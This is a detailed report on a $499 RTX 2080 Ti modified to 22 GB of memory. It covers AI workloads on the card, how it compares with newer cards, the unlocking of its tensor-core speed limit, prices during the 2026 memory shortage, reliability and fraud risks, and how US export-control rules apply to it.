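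A better connection between cards helps somewhat. In *Budget Dual RTX 5060 Ti*, letting two cards exchange data directly, without going through the computer's main memory, raised output by 8% to 14%. Unlike many later gaming cards, the RTX 2080 Ti has a connector for NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. The connector joins only two cards, so in a computer with four, some traffic still has to go through the PCIe slots.

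A developer called weicj has written a version of vLLM for two 22 GB RTX 2080 Ti cards joined by NVLink. According to SourcePulse's project summary, *vLLM-2080Ti-Definitive*, the software generates more than 100 tokens per second with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at 8 bits per weight. Together, the cards can read the model's 27 GB of weights only about 46 times a second, so multi-token prediction must be producing at least two tokens per read on average. The developer designed the software to serve one request at a time as fast as possible, so it is poorly suited to many simultaneous users.

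This is probably the best result anyone has reported for these cards, because it combines high speed with 8-bit weights, which reduce quality very little. It took special software, so a buyer who installs an ordinary program will probably get a worse result.

Four cards together have 88 GB, enough for a 120-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits with plenty of room left for text. Many models of that size use a mixture of experts, so they can run at a reasonable speed even when the owner splits them across the cards by layers.

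### Images and fine-tuning

Most image generators are diffusion models. They start with random noise and remove a little of it in each of perhaps 20 or 30 steps until a picture is left. In every step the GPU runs the model on the whole image, so each weight it reads is used on thousands of small patches. Calculation speed therefore matters more than bandwidth, and the RTX 2080 Ti's age is a bigger handicap than it is with text. Nasir expects heavier image models to run slowly on the card because it lacks newer number formats.

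The extra memory still helps with image models. FLUX.1, a popular one from 2024, has 12 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter it needs 24 GB, slightly more than the modified card has. At 8 bits it needs 12 GB, which fits on the modified card but is slightly too much for the original 11 GB card. Image generators also use a separate model to interpret the user's description, and 22 GB may be enough to keep both in memory.

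Ordinary fine-tuning requires the GPU to store about 16 bytes for each parameter it adjusts: the parameter itself, the direction in which to change it, and running averages of past changes. Adjusting all 27 billion parameters of a Qwen model this way would take about 432 GB, which is far more than the card's 22 GB.

Adapters avoid most of this. LoRA, a common method, freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each large one. For a matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers, the pair might be 5,120 by 16 and 16 by 5,120, which is 163,840 numbers to train instead of 26 million. Adapters for a whole model might have 100 million parameters and need about 1.6 GB, and the frozen weights can stay at 4.5 bits per weight.

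By that estimate, a 27-billion-parameter model and its adapters would take about 17 GB. The remaining 6 or 7 GB has to hold the intermediate results of training, which grow with the length of the examples, so training would work only with short examples. A model of 8 or 14 billion parameters would leave much more room. The California seller's 2024 recommendation of the card for fine-tuning was realistic for adapters, but training a large model from scratch on it was never practical.

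### How far this is from the strongest open-weight models

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model in early December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it 93 days behind the best proprietary models. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active for each token. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) lists the files at about 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits, and concludes that running the model on one machine with consumer graphics cards is basically impossible.

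Sixty modified cards would barely hold the 4-bit weights, leaving almost no memory for text, and would use about 15 kilowatts. The active weights for a single token take up 52 GB, more than two of the cards can hold. MiniMax-M4, another Chinese model, is nearly the same size, with 2.74 trillion parameters and 66 billion active (Local Model Watch, *MiniMax-M4*, 2026), and models this large need racks of AI accelerators.

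The difference in ability is smaller than the difference in size. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Qwen reports a score of 73.0 for its 27-billion-parameter model, up from 63.4 for the previous version. Claude Opus 4.6, a large proprietary model that Anthropic has since replaced with stronger ones, scored 78.2. The gap was wider on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, where the Qwen model scored 30.8 and Opus 4.6 scored 40.0.

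Qwen also lists a higher score for its model than for Opus 4.6 on the programming test SWE-bench Pro, but the comparison isn't fair because Qwen used Anthropic's published score for Opus and ran its own model on a corrected version of the test.

A buyer of the $499 card may not get these results either. Qwen ran several of the coding tests with a context window of 256,000 tokens, which the card can hold only with a heavily compressed cache, and 4-bit weights may lower the scores further. But the new Qwen version improved on the old one with the same 27 billion parameters, so an owner who ran the old model on a 22 GB card could download the new one and run it on the same hardware.

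## How does the modified card compare with newer cards in tests?

Doubling the memory makes an RTX 2080 Ti faster only at jobs that don't fit in 11 GB. The gain on those jobs can be large, but a newer card with less memory may still be faster. In an AI image test by PC Games Hardware, the 22 GB card finished more than 200 seconds sooner than an 11 GB one, but a 16 GB RTX 5070 Ti from 2025 took only about 85 seconds in total. One reason is that the newer card can calculate with compact number formats that the older card's Turing tensor cores don't support. Those cores also had an artificial speed limit, which modders removed in October 2026, but removing it barely affects how fast the card generates text.

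### When 11 GB is too little

TechSpot's *The 22GB GeForce RTX 2080 Ti mod* (2026) describes how PC Games Hardware deliberately picked nine of the most memory-hungry games it knew and set them to maximum quality. The magazine acknowledged that nearly every other game runs fine in 11 GB, so these results show the modification at its best.

Most of the nine games ran about equally well on the 22 GB and 11 GB cards at 1440p (2560 by 1440 pixels). The exceptions were Flight Simulator 2024, which ran 29% faster with 22 GB, and Spider-Man 2, which ran 22% faster. Both games load a huge open world piece by piece, and on the 11 GB card some of that data ended up in the computer's ordinary memory. An RTX 2080 Ti can read ordinary memory at about 16 GB per second, compared with 616 GB per second for its own VRAM.

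The gap between the 11 GB card and the modified one grew at 4K with frame generation, which inserts computed frames between the ones the game renders and needs additional memory. 青山 reported that Flight Simulator rose from 30.2 to 52.5 frames per second on the modified card and Spider-Man 2 gained 64%. Indiana Jones and the Great Circle crashed every time on the 11 GB card. But Cyberpunk 2077 and Gears of War: E-Day gained nothing, according to HardverFokusz.hu. The two cards have the same GPU, so the extra memory doesn't speed up games that fit in 11 GB.

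### The image test against an RTX 5070 Ti

In the hardest AI task, a language model rewrote the user's prompt and an image model then produced the first picture. The 11 GB card in this comparison was factory-overclocked, meaning its maker had set it to run a little faster than standard. The 200 seconds that the modified card saved must therefore come from its memory.

A task like this is hard for a card with little VRAM because it uses two models. If they don't both fit, the program has to remove one to make room for the other, or leave part of a model in ordinary memory. The time to the first image probably also includes loading the models, so someone who makes fifty pictures in a row might save less time on each of the later ones.

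TechSpot gives the time saved but not the total time for either old card. The modified card took longer than the RTX 5070 Ti's 85 seconds, so the 11 GB card must have taken at least 285 seconds, more than three times as long as the RTX 5070 Ti. The modified card's time could be anything from slightly over 85 seconds to several minutes. PurePC's *Przerobiony GeForce RTX 2080 Ti otrzymał 22 GB GDDR6* (2026) concludes that the extra memory isn't enough to compete with the RTX 5070 Ti in AI, which suggests the gap was not small.

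This test covered one kind of job on one modified card. It's good evidence that 22 GB of memory doesn't make up for an old GPU in image generation, at least when the newer card has enough memory for the task. We can't infer much from it about language models, which depend much more on memory.

### The number formats that Turing lacks

Computers store fractions and very large numbers in a form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some hold the digits, and the rest hold the exponent, which sets how large the number is. FP16 has 10 bits for the digits and 5 for the exponent, and its largest number is 65,504. BF16 also uses 16 bits, with 7 for the digits and 8 for the exponent, so it is less precise but can hold numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸. The most common version of FP8 has only 3 bits for the digits and 4 for the exponent.

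Turing's tensor cores can multiply FP16 numbers but not BF16 or FP8 ones. Nvidia added BF16 to its gaming cards with the RTX 30 series in 2020 and FP8 with the RTX 40 series in 2022. The RTX 5070 Ti supports both.

The lack of BF16 is mostly an inconvenience. Developers publish many language models in BF16, but a program can convert the weights to FP16, which takes the same amount of memory. Weights usually convert well because they are small numbers, but intermediate results can be much larger. If one exceeds 65,504, it becomes infinity in FP16, and the model's answer or picture may be garbage.

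To avoid this, a program can do the sensitive steps in 32-bit precision (FP32). Those numbers take twice the space, and Turing multiplies them on its ordinary cores. The University of Tübingen lists a peak of 13.4 TFLOPS (trillion calculations per second) for FP32, a quarter of the 53.8 TFLOPS that the tensor cores reach with FP16 inputs and 32-bit sums.

FP8 matters more in the image test. TechSpot explains that Turing must use FP16 instead, so the same model takes far more memory, and a newer card with 16 GB can therefore fit a larger model than an older card with 22 GB. At FP16's 2 bytes per parameter, 22 GB holds at most 11.8 billion parameters, while at FP8's 1 byte per parameter, 16 GB holds up to 17.2 billion.

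That comparison assumes that the program keeps the whole model in FP16. Some programs store the weights in 8 bits and convert each part just before using it, which lets the old card keep its memory advantage. The conversion still takes time, and the old card then calculates in FP16, while the newer card can multiply the FP8 numbers directly at up to twice its FP16 speed.

Turing has fast arithmetic for 8-bit whole numbers, with a peak of 215 trillion operations per second. But software has to be written to use it, and a model published in FP8 isn't in the right format.

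### Language models on newer 16 GB cards

The missing formats matter less for language models because people who run these models at home mostly use quantized files, which take the same space on any card. Memory bandwidth matters more, and some new cards have less of it than the RTX 2080 Ti.

In August, TechSpot said the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti was probably the closest modern alternative. Its memory bandwidth is 448 GB/s, about a quarter less than the RTX 2080 Ti's 616 GB/s. The RTX 5070 Ti has 896 GB/s.

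| Card | VRAM | Speed ceiling, 8-billion-parameter model | Left over after loading a 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified RTX 2080 Ti | 22 GB | 137 tokens/s | 8.4 GB |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | 100 tokens/s | 2.0 GB |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | 199 tokens/s | 2.0 GB |

These figures are calculations for models at 4.5 bits per weight, not test results. They suggest that the RTX 5070 Ti is better for generating text with a small model, and the modified card is better for running a 27-billion-parameter model on a long text. The larger model would leave about two gigabytes free on the RTX 5070 Ti, which is hardly enough for the program's working memory, let alone a cache. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen4-35B-A3B doesn't fit on either new card because it needs 19.7 GB at this precision.

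For reading prompts, the newer generation's tensor cores should help.

### Does current software still support Turing?

Nvidia's current AI software still supports the RTX 2080 Ti, but the card's generation, Turing, is now the oldest it supports. Most AI programs for Nvidia GPUs rely on CUDA, the company's platform for running general calculations on them. In 2025, Nvidia dropped three older generations (Maxwell, Pascal and Volta) from CUDA 13.0 but kept Turing. The documentation for the later CUDA 13.3 includes Nvidia's *Turing Tuning Guide*.

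People were using these cards with recent software in the autumn of 2026, although documentation doesn't guarantee that a particular program works. PC Games Hardware ran Gears of War: E-Day, released on 6 October, and the modders who removed the speed limit were using Nvidia's regular driver. Neither the driver nor CUDA treats the 22 GB card as a separate product, so it should be supported for as long as the original is.

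Support from other developers is less consistent. FlashAttention-2, widely used software that speeds up a model's attention layers, came out in 2023 for the RTX 30 series and later. Its developers told owners of Turing cards to use the previous version. Programs that depend on such software may need a slower substitute on an RTX 2080 Ti, or someone has to adapt them, as weicj did with vLLM.

Notebookcheck says there is a "plethora" of language models designed specifically for the Turing-based card, but it doesn't name any. The programs that run the models are more likely to have been adapted than the models themselves. The Qwen models in the earlier speed tests are the same ones people run on newer GPUs.

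Nvidia will probably drop Turing the next time it shortens the list of supported generations. Owners can keep using their cards with old drivers and programs, but new models often need newer software, and those models get harder to run as developers stop building for the old GPU.

### Why GeForce tensor cores run at half speed

A tensor core multiplies two small grids of numbers and adds the result to a running total. According to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Turing*, the numbers it multiplies are in FP16, and the total can be in FP16 or FP32.

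The choice matters because a single result in an AI model may be the sum of thousands of products, and FP16 is too imprecise for long sums. Between 2,048 and 4,096, it can store only even numbers. A program that keeps adding 1 to an FP16 total will get stuck at 2,048, because the computer rounds 2,049 down to 2,048. An FP32 total doesn't have this problem until it is far larger, so most training and much inference use FP32 for the sums.

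On GeForce cards, this more accurate method runs at half speed. The RTX 2080 Ti has 544 tensor cores, each of which can do 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle. At the card's standard boost clock of 1.545 GHz, that gives:

544 × 128 × 1.545 billion ≈ 107.6 TFLOPS

The card reaches this rate with 16-bit sums. With 32-bit sums, the specification is 53.8 TFLOPS.

The RTX 2080 Ti's GPU can calculate with 32-bit sums faster than the card allows. A small benchmark on GitHub ran the same kind of calculation on an RTX 2080 Ti and a Titan RTX, which have the same type of GPU. The Titan took about 5.5 seconds with either 16-bit or 32-bit sums, while the RTX 2080 Ti took 5.3 seconds with 16-bit sums and 10.3 seconds with 32-bit ones. Each time comes from a single run, but the developer put the measurement error at less than half a second, much too small to explain the 32-bit gap.

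Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* notes that Nvidia lists the limit in its published specifications and doesn't apply it to the professional cards of the Turing generation or the one after it. Olšan argues in *Odemykání GPU je zpět. Mod obnovuje uměle omezený výkon karet GeForce* that Nvidia probably wanted to stop businesses from buying cheap gaming cards instead of professional ones. The limit doesn't slow down games, because they hardly use this kind of calculation.

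### What changed when modders removed the limit

In October 2026, a developer called Zagitta published software that removes the limit on RTX 30 cards. It changes a speed setting inside the GPU before Nvidia's driver starts. Other developers adapted it for the RTX 40 series and the RTX 2080 Ti. The developer of the RTX 2080 Ti version, turing-unlock, tested it on a 22 GB card, according to TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* (2026).

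Harper (2026), in *Modders Unlock GeForce RTX 20, 30 And 40 GPUs*, reproduces a social media post with the most impressive results:

| Card | What the figures measure | Before (TFLOPS) | After (TFLOPS) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | FP16 with 32-bit sums | 59.9 | 111 | 85% |
| RTX 3090 | Matrix multiplication in PyTorch, a common AI toolkit | 73.0 | 122.8 | 68% |
| RTX 3090 Ti | BF16 matrix multiplication | 87.5 | 157.4 | 80% |
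| RTX 4090 | Peak FP16 instruction rate | 165.6 | 331.6 | 100% |

The RTX 2080 Ti's starting figure is above the official 53.8 TFLOPS because cards often run faster than their advertised clock speed.

These figures aren't all comparable. The RTX 4090's is the least useful because it measures how quickly the GPU can issue instructions when it is doing little else. An independent owner who ran real matrix calculations on an RTX 4090 found gains of 12% to 34%. On the RTX 3090 Ti, FP16 improved by 35%, less than half as much as BF16.

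The RTX 2080 Ti's gain is also smaller in fuller tests. Turing-unlock's developer measured gains of 36% to 64% in FP16 matrix multiplication, depending on matrix size. A full multiplication also moves numbers in and out of memory, which the change doesn't speed up, and the card may reach its power limit before the tensor cores reach their maximum speed. The 36% to 64% range is therefore a better guide for buyers than the 85% figure.

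The gain is even smaller for language models. TechSpot reports that they generate text at almost the same speed, because memory bandwidth is still the bottleneck, but process prompts 14% to 36% faster. If that holds for the modified card, a 30,667-token prompt that took about a minute to process would take 44 to 53 seconds.

Image generation and fine-tuning should benefit most, since both do a lot of this arithmetic. None of these reports gives an image-generation time for an unlocked RTX 2080 Ti, so it's unclear how much of the RTX 5070 Ti's lead would disappear. Some of it would remain, because removing the limit doesn't add FP8 or BF16 support to Turing.

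The change lasts only until the computer restarts, so a failed attempt shouldn't leave the card permanently unusable. It works mainly on Linux, although a few experimental Windows versions exist.

Heat is a more serious concern. Zagitta considers damage very unlikely because the card's normal power and temperature controls stay on. Turing-unlock's developer warns that the tensor cores use so much power at full load that it could damage the card. Caution seems wiser for an eight-year-old card with replacement memory, especially since the developer was working with one.

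Nvidia may also try to block the change. Olšan notes that the company used driver updates against similar tools that removed its limits on cryptocurrency mining. An owner could keep an older driver, but then couldn't run new software that needs a later one.

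## Is $499 a good price, and what does the buyer risk?

$499 was a good price in August 2026 for someone who needed about 20 GB of VRAM on one Nvidia card. Used cards with 24 GB cost $300 to $700 more, and a worldwide memory shortage was making new cards more expensive. The main risk is that a solder joint fails after the buyer's right to a refund has expired.

### Price per gigabyte

Nasir compared the card with three used 24 GB models on eBay: the Titan RTX at about $800, the Quadro RTX 6000 at close to $900 and the RTX 3090 at around $1,200. New cards with that much memory cost far more, so the realistic new alternative has 16 GB. *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China* (Mujtaba, 2026) lists the lowest Chinese prices in late July for two 16 GB cards. In the US, a customer paid Walmart $1,099 for a 16 GB RTX 5070 Ti, according to TweakTown's *Redditor buys an RTX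 5070 Ti for $1,099 from Walmart* (2026).

| Card | VRAM | Price | Price per GB | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified RTX 2080 Ti (eBay, August) | 22 GB | $499 | $23 | 616 GB/s |
| Titan RTX (used, eBay, August) | 24 GB | $800 | $33 | 672 GB/s |
| Quadro RTX 6000 (used, eBay, August) | 24 GB | $900 | $38 | 672 GB/s |
| RTX 3090 (used, eBay, August) | 24 GB | $1,200 | $50 | 936 GB/s |
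| Radeon RX 9060 XT (new, China, July) | 16 GB | $412 | $26 | 320 GB/s |
| RTX 5060 Ti (new, China, July) | 16 GB | $679 | $42 | 448 GB/s |
| RTX 5070 Ti (new, US, September) | 16 GB | $1,099 | $69 | 896 GB/s |

The modified card is the cheapest of these per gigabyte and for its bandwidth. It costs 81 cents per GB/s, while the others cost between $1.19 and $1.52.

Price per gigabyte can mislead, though, because a card is worth much less to a buyer if it doesn't have enough memory for the model they want to run. AMD's Radeon RX 9060 XT nearly matches the modified card's price per gigabyte, but a 27-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits per parameter would nearly fill its memory. It also can't run programs written only for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform.

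Price per gigabyte also doesn't account for how fast a card calculates, so the RTX 5070 Ti looks like a bad deal here even though it easily beat the modified card in the image test. The measure is of little use to someone who mostly makes pictures.

The Titan RTX is probably the fairest comparison, since it has the same type of GPU. It costs $301 more and has 2 GB more memory, 9% more bandwidth and tensor cores without the half-speed limit. Its memory chips were also soldered on at a factory, which may be the best reason to pay the extra money.

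### Upgrading an unmodified card

Reported prices for an ordinary 11 GB card vary widely. BestValueGPU's *RTX 2080 Ti Price* put the used price on eBay at $269 in March 2026. In April, a seller on Jawa, a marketplace for used computer parts, was asking $275 (*NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2080 Ti Founders Edition*, 2026). But in August 青山 gave a range of $450 to $600, and TechSpot's figure was even higher.

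Some of that difference may be a real increase over the summer, but some probably comes from comparing ordinary sales with asking prices for cards in good condition. For anyone buying or selling one, recent sale prices are a better guide than asking prices.

For comparison, a Japanese repair shop doubles the memory on a customer's own card for 45,000 yen ($282). Tom's Hardware translates the shop's name as roughly "AI to GPU Expert" and places it in Saitama Prefecture, next to Tokyo. It calculates the charge as about $25 per gigabyte, counting only the 11 GB the customer gains, although the shop has to remove the old chips and install 22 GB.

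The same error makes the shop's memory stock look larger than it was. Tom's Hardware calculates that a delivery of 200 Samsung chips would upgrade 36 cards, but each card needs eleven chips, so the delivery is enough for 18 cards.

For people who already own an RTX 2080 Ti, the upgrade costs $217 less than a ready-made modified card at the Hong Kong price. Selling the old card and buying a modified one is therefore cheaper if the sale brings in more than $217 after fees and postage. The March price is close to that limit, and the August prices are far above it. TechSpot nevertheless suggests that the upgrade makes more sense for these owners than a ready-made card.

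The Japanese service is therefore best for an owner whose card would sell for little, perhaps because its fan is worn or its case is damaged. It may also suit someone who knows the card's history and wants to keep its quieter cooler. People who don't own a card would have to find one for less than $217, as the Reddit user who bought four for $150 each did.

Price per gigabyte can also be misleading for those four cards. Together they have 44 GB for $600, or about $14 per gigabyte, but the owner needs a computer with room for all four and has to split any large model between them.

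The Japanese shop also sold finished cards. The cheapest Tom's Hardware found was an MSI model at $428, or $19 per gigabyte, which is cheaper than the Hong Kong offer. The shop sells through the marketplace Mercari, so a buyer outside Japan may have to pay a forwarding service as well as postage. Import taxes can raise the price of either shop's cards.

### A year of electricity

The card's power rating is 250 watts. Four hours a day at full load comes to:

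0.25 kW × 4 hours × 365 days = 365 kWh

At 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, in the range US households pay, that is about $66 a year. Running the card at full load around the clock would use 2,190 kWh a year and cost $394, so after about 15 months the buyer would have spent more on electricity than on the card. These figures leave out the rest of the computer.

A new RTX 5060 Ti is rated at 180 watts and would save about $18 a year in electricity at four hours of use a day. At the prices in the table, those savings would take almost ten years to cover the $180 difference in price, or less than two years if the cards ran constantly. But the modified card generates text faster, so it might finish the same work sooner and use less electricity than this comparison assumes.

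### The memory shortage of 2026

Computers, phones and graphics cards all use DRAM, memory that holds data while a chip is working on it. The RTX 2080 Ti uses GDDR6, a type of DRAM for graphics cards, and GDDR7 is a newer version. AI accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of DRAM chips stacked on top of one another.

A few large companies make most of the world's DRAM, and they can use much of their capacity for whichever type earns the most. In 2026 that was memory for AI data centres. The Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce estimated in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that the major cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98% that year, and that DRAM and flash storage chips would account for 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

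*Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026) reports that by the end of June the shortage had spread from high-bandwidth memory to almost every other kind. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4%. Suppliers therefore earned about four and a half times as much for the same amount of memory, through both higher prices and a shift towards more expensive types.

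Suppliers were also cutting GDDR6 production and gradually leaving that market, even as some computer brands were considering GDDR6 again in the autumn to save money, according to 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*. Suppliers couldn't easily replace the lost output with GDDR7 because server memory was taking up the advanced production lines.

Graphics card prices rose sharply in July. TechSpot's *Graphics card prices jump by up to 20% in China* (2026) cites distributor price lists showing that two of MSI's RTX 5080 models rose from 9,999 to 11,999 yuan (about $1,773) in seven days. Nvidia sells the GPU and memory to card makers as a kit, so the makers pay more as soon as memory prices rise. The latest increase reportedly added 1,200 yuan ($177) to the cost of a 16 GB card. Some shops then held back stock, hoping to sell it for more later, which can make a shortage worse.

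The increases reached American shops in August. Tom's Hardware's *GeForce RTX 50-series GPU prices spike as much as 39%* found that the median price on the retail site Newegg had risen 36% for the RTX 5070 and 27% for the RTX 5060.

Used card prices followed, but rose less sharply. Murtaza reported that they went up 5.7% on average over six weeks of eBay tracking that ended in September, though two powerful models, the RTX 5080 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX, went up 27%. A buyer who waited for the market to calm down that autumn would have paid more.

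TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2 November 2026) found that new cards cost 35% more than three months earlier. It compared the cheapest available card of each model in ten countries, so the increase wasn't just due to shops adding expensive versions. In the United States, Nvidia's entry-level RTX 5050 had gone from $310 to $420 in a month, although most of the other countries saw much smaller rises for that model.

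Memory prices were still rising in late 2026, but more slowly. In November TrendForce forecast an increase of 10% to 15% for general-purpose DRAM in the fourth quarter, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That was well below the 30% to 40% analysts had warned of in July. TrendForce's forecasts for the four quarters of 2027 add up to a further increase of 8% to 31%. If those forecasts are right, cards with a lot of memory won't get cheap again soon.

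### Why was the price still $499?

The California seller was already asking $499 for a 22 GB card in February 2024, when memory was much cheaper. Nobody has published either seller's costs, so any explanation of the unchanged price is an inference.

The most likely explanation is that the workshops aren't paying the prices that card makers pay. The July increase alone added about $11 per gigabyte to a new card. At that rate, 22 GB would have cost $243 more, and a shop could hardly absorb that and still sell the card for $499.

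The Japanese shop's prices also suggest a cheaper source of chips. It charges $282 for eleven chips and the labour, so it must be paying less than $26 per chip. VIK-on paid about $25 per chip years before the shortage.

The workshops may have old stock, or they may use chips from dead cards, as Notebookcheck supposes. Salvaged chips should rise in price with new ones, since their owners can sell them to anyone. But the rise may lag, and few other businesses want used GDDR6.

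The old cards may have been cheaper too. A used RTX 2080 Ti cost $300 to $400 in early 2024 and about $269 in March 2026, so a shop that bought its stock in the spring could have paid $30 to $130 less per card than in early 2024. The Japanese shop charges $146 more for a finished card than for an upgrade, which suggests that it gets old cards for about as little as the Reddit user did.

Competition could explain the rest. By August 2026 a customer could choose between shops in several countries, including one that charged $428, so a seller asking $700 might have struggled to find buyers.

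Cheap memory chips probably matter most, because the market price of memory has changed more than that of any other part. If so, the price of modified cards may jump when the workshops run out of old stock.

### Faults, noise and wear

PC Games Hardware's test card worked, but the publication warned that careless soldering can cause faults that appear only weeks later, according to TechSpot. The metal and the board expand and shrink at slightly different rates as the card heats up and cools. A weak joint can make contact at first and then crack after many heating and cooling cycles.

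A memory fault may cause a crash, but it can also leave a wrong value in memory. Gaming cards like the RTX 2080 Ti don't have error correction for their VRAM, so a wrong value in a model's weights could make its answers worse without any warning. The Quadro RTX 6000 has error correction, which might justify its higher price for someone doing paid work.

A new owner can look for weak joints by running a program that fills all 22 GB for several hours, letting the card cool and then repeating the test. This also checks that the extra memory exists.

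The blower cooler is also "very loud", according to TechSpot, and a home user may sit next to it for hours. The owner can use Nvidia's software to lower the card's power limit, which reduces heat and fan speed. This should slow text generation only a little.

The $499 RTX 2080 Ti has no manufacturer's warranty, but a used Titan RTX from 2018 won't have one either, because graphics card warranties usually last a few years. Only the new 16 GB cards have a clear advantage on warranty.

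Years of mining may have worn out the card's memory and cooler, but the workshop replaces the memory and often the cooler. The original GPU and the parts that supply its power stay on the board and may still be worn.

No one has published a failure rate for these cards. Most of the evidence from buyers is feedback from at least 38 Hong Kong customers whose cards worked.

If cards that fail early can't be refunded and buyers replace them at $499 each, the average cost of a working card reaches the Titan RTX's $800 when about 38% fail (499 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 800). This assumes that the Titan never fails and puts no value on the buyer's time, so the real limit is lower. A hobbyist may accept that risk more easily than a business that needs the card every day.

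### Fake cards and eBay's protection

High prices have also attracted counterfeiters. *Scammers Now Selling Fake NVIDIA RTX Graphics Cards With Glued-Down Plastic GPUs* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes a supposed RTX 4090 from China whose GPU was a piece of plastic and whose memory chips were scrap. The markings gave a production date in 2030. The asking price of 1,500 yuan (about $220) should have been a warning, since real RTX 4090s were selling for well over $1,500.

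Other cards are real only on the outside. Nasir reported on a used RTX 4090 from eBay that arrived without a GPU or memory. TweakTown's *Redditor buys an RTX 4080, opens it up* describes a similar card that cost $200, though its buyer knew it was damaged. The site advises people to ask for proof that a used card runs.

A card with a plastic GPU fails as soon as someone plugs it in, so the 38 buyers can't have received one. A more plausible fraud with a modified RTX 2080 Ti is a card that reports 22 GB but has less, or one with poor-quality memory. The buyer might not notice either problem until a large model fails to load.

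eBay's Money Back Guarantee normally covers an item that doesn't arrive, arrives faulty or doesn't match its description. The buyer usually has 30 days after delivery to report the problem. Under Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 returned to eBay seller with GPU and VRAM chips missing*, one reader complained that he had sold a card with no returns allowed, and that eBay still let the buyer claim two weeks later that it had failed. That is one annoyed seller's account, but it suggests that a buyer with a faulty card has a reasonable chance.

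The guarantee is much less help if a joint cracks in the third month. By then the buyer depends on the shop's goodwill and would probably have to post the card back to Hong Kong for repair, so it makes sense to run the long memory tests in the first week.

Returns can also turn into disputes, because some buyers remove the chips from a good card and send back the rest. A reader of Nasir's report therefore recommends filming the delivery, the unpacking and the first time the card is switched on.

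## Which AI chips are Chinese buyers cut off from, and is this card one of them?

US export controls cover Nvidia's AI accelerators and its fastest gaming cards, but not the RTX 2080 Ti. Under the rules in force in December 2026, a company can send the 11 GB or 22 GB version of the card to an ordinary customer in mainland China or Hong Kong without a licence. The US government agreed to license one strong accelerator, the H200, but China turned most of those chips away, and Nvidia stopped selling them there in November.

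### The first controls and the RTX 4090

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. It introduced the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. The rule also restricted goods for supercomputers in China. BIS explained that the Chinese government had "mobilized vast resources" to modernize its military, partly through military-civil fusion, a strategy of putting civilian technology to military use.

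The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure of calculating speed that BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. Chips that train a large model together constantly swap results, so a fast connection is a sign that a chip is meant for that work.

Nvidia's A100 accelerator met both conditions, so the company slowed the chip's connection to other chips to 400 GB per second and sold the slower version in China as the A800. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale the same month the rule came out, scored above 4,800 but had no fast connection to other chips, so Nvidia could export it too.

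BIS closed both gaps a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old tests with simpler ones that did not depend on connection speed. Nvidia told investors that month that the new rule covered the A800 and the RTX 4090. Nasir was referring to this restriction when he traced memory upgrades to Chinese workshops that could no longer easily get the RTX 4090.

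### TPP and performance density

BIS (2025) gives the definitions in the January 2025 version of the rule. The formula for calculating speed is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second. Chip makers usually count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the TFLOPS or TOPS figure on a specification sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies.

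Including the bit length puts different number formats on one scale. A chip scores 4,800 if it does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip's score varies by format, the highest counts. BIS uses the best figure the maker advertises, but leaves out sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in a model's weights and often lets companies advertise twice the speed.

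Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. If BIS limited TPP alone, a company could design smaller accelerators that each score below 4,800 and sell customers more of them. Shrinking a chip lowers its TPP but not its density, so BIS can use density to control small modern accelerators without also controlling every slow chip.

| TPP | Performance density | Level of control |
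|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Stricter |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Stricter |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Lighter |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Lighter |

Both levels require a licence for China. Under the lighter one, an exporter of data-centre chips may be able to notify BIS in advance instead, though BIS can still require a licence application.

The rules are more lenient for gaming chips. The controls in the table don't apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if it wasn't designed or marketed for data centres. At 4,800 or more, the chip is controlled, but the exporter can try the notification route. In practice, Nvidia stopped selling the RTX 4090 in China and replaced it with the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower version with a TPP just under 4,800.

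### The RTX 2080 Ti's score

At its standard clock speed, the RTX 2080 Ti's tensor cores reach 107.6 TFLOPS in FP16, and its TU102 GPU has an area of 754 mm². That gives:

TPP = 107.6 × 16 ≈ 1,722

performance density = 1,722 ÷ 754 ≈ 2.3

Nvidia's Founders Edition is slightly faster, at 113.8 TFLOPS, which raises the scores to about 1,821 and 2.4. These may be the better figures to use because BIS uses the maker's highest figure, but the result is the same.

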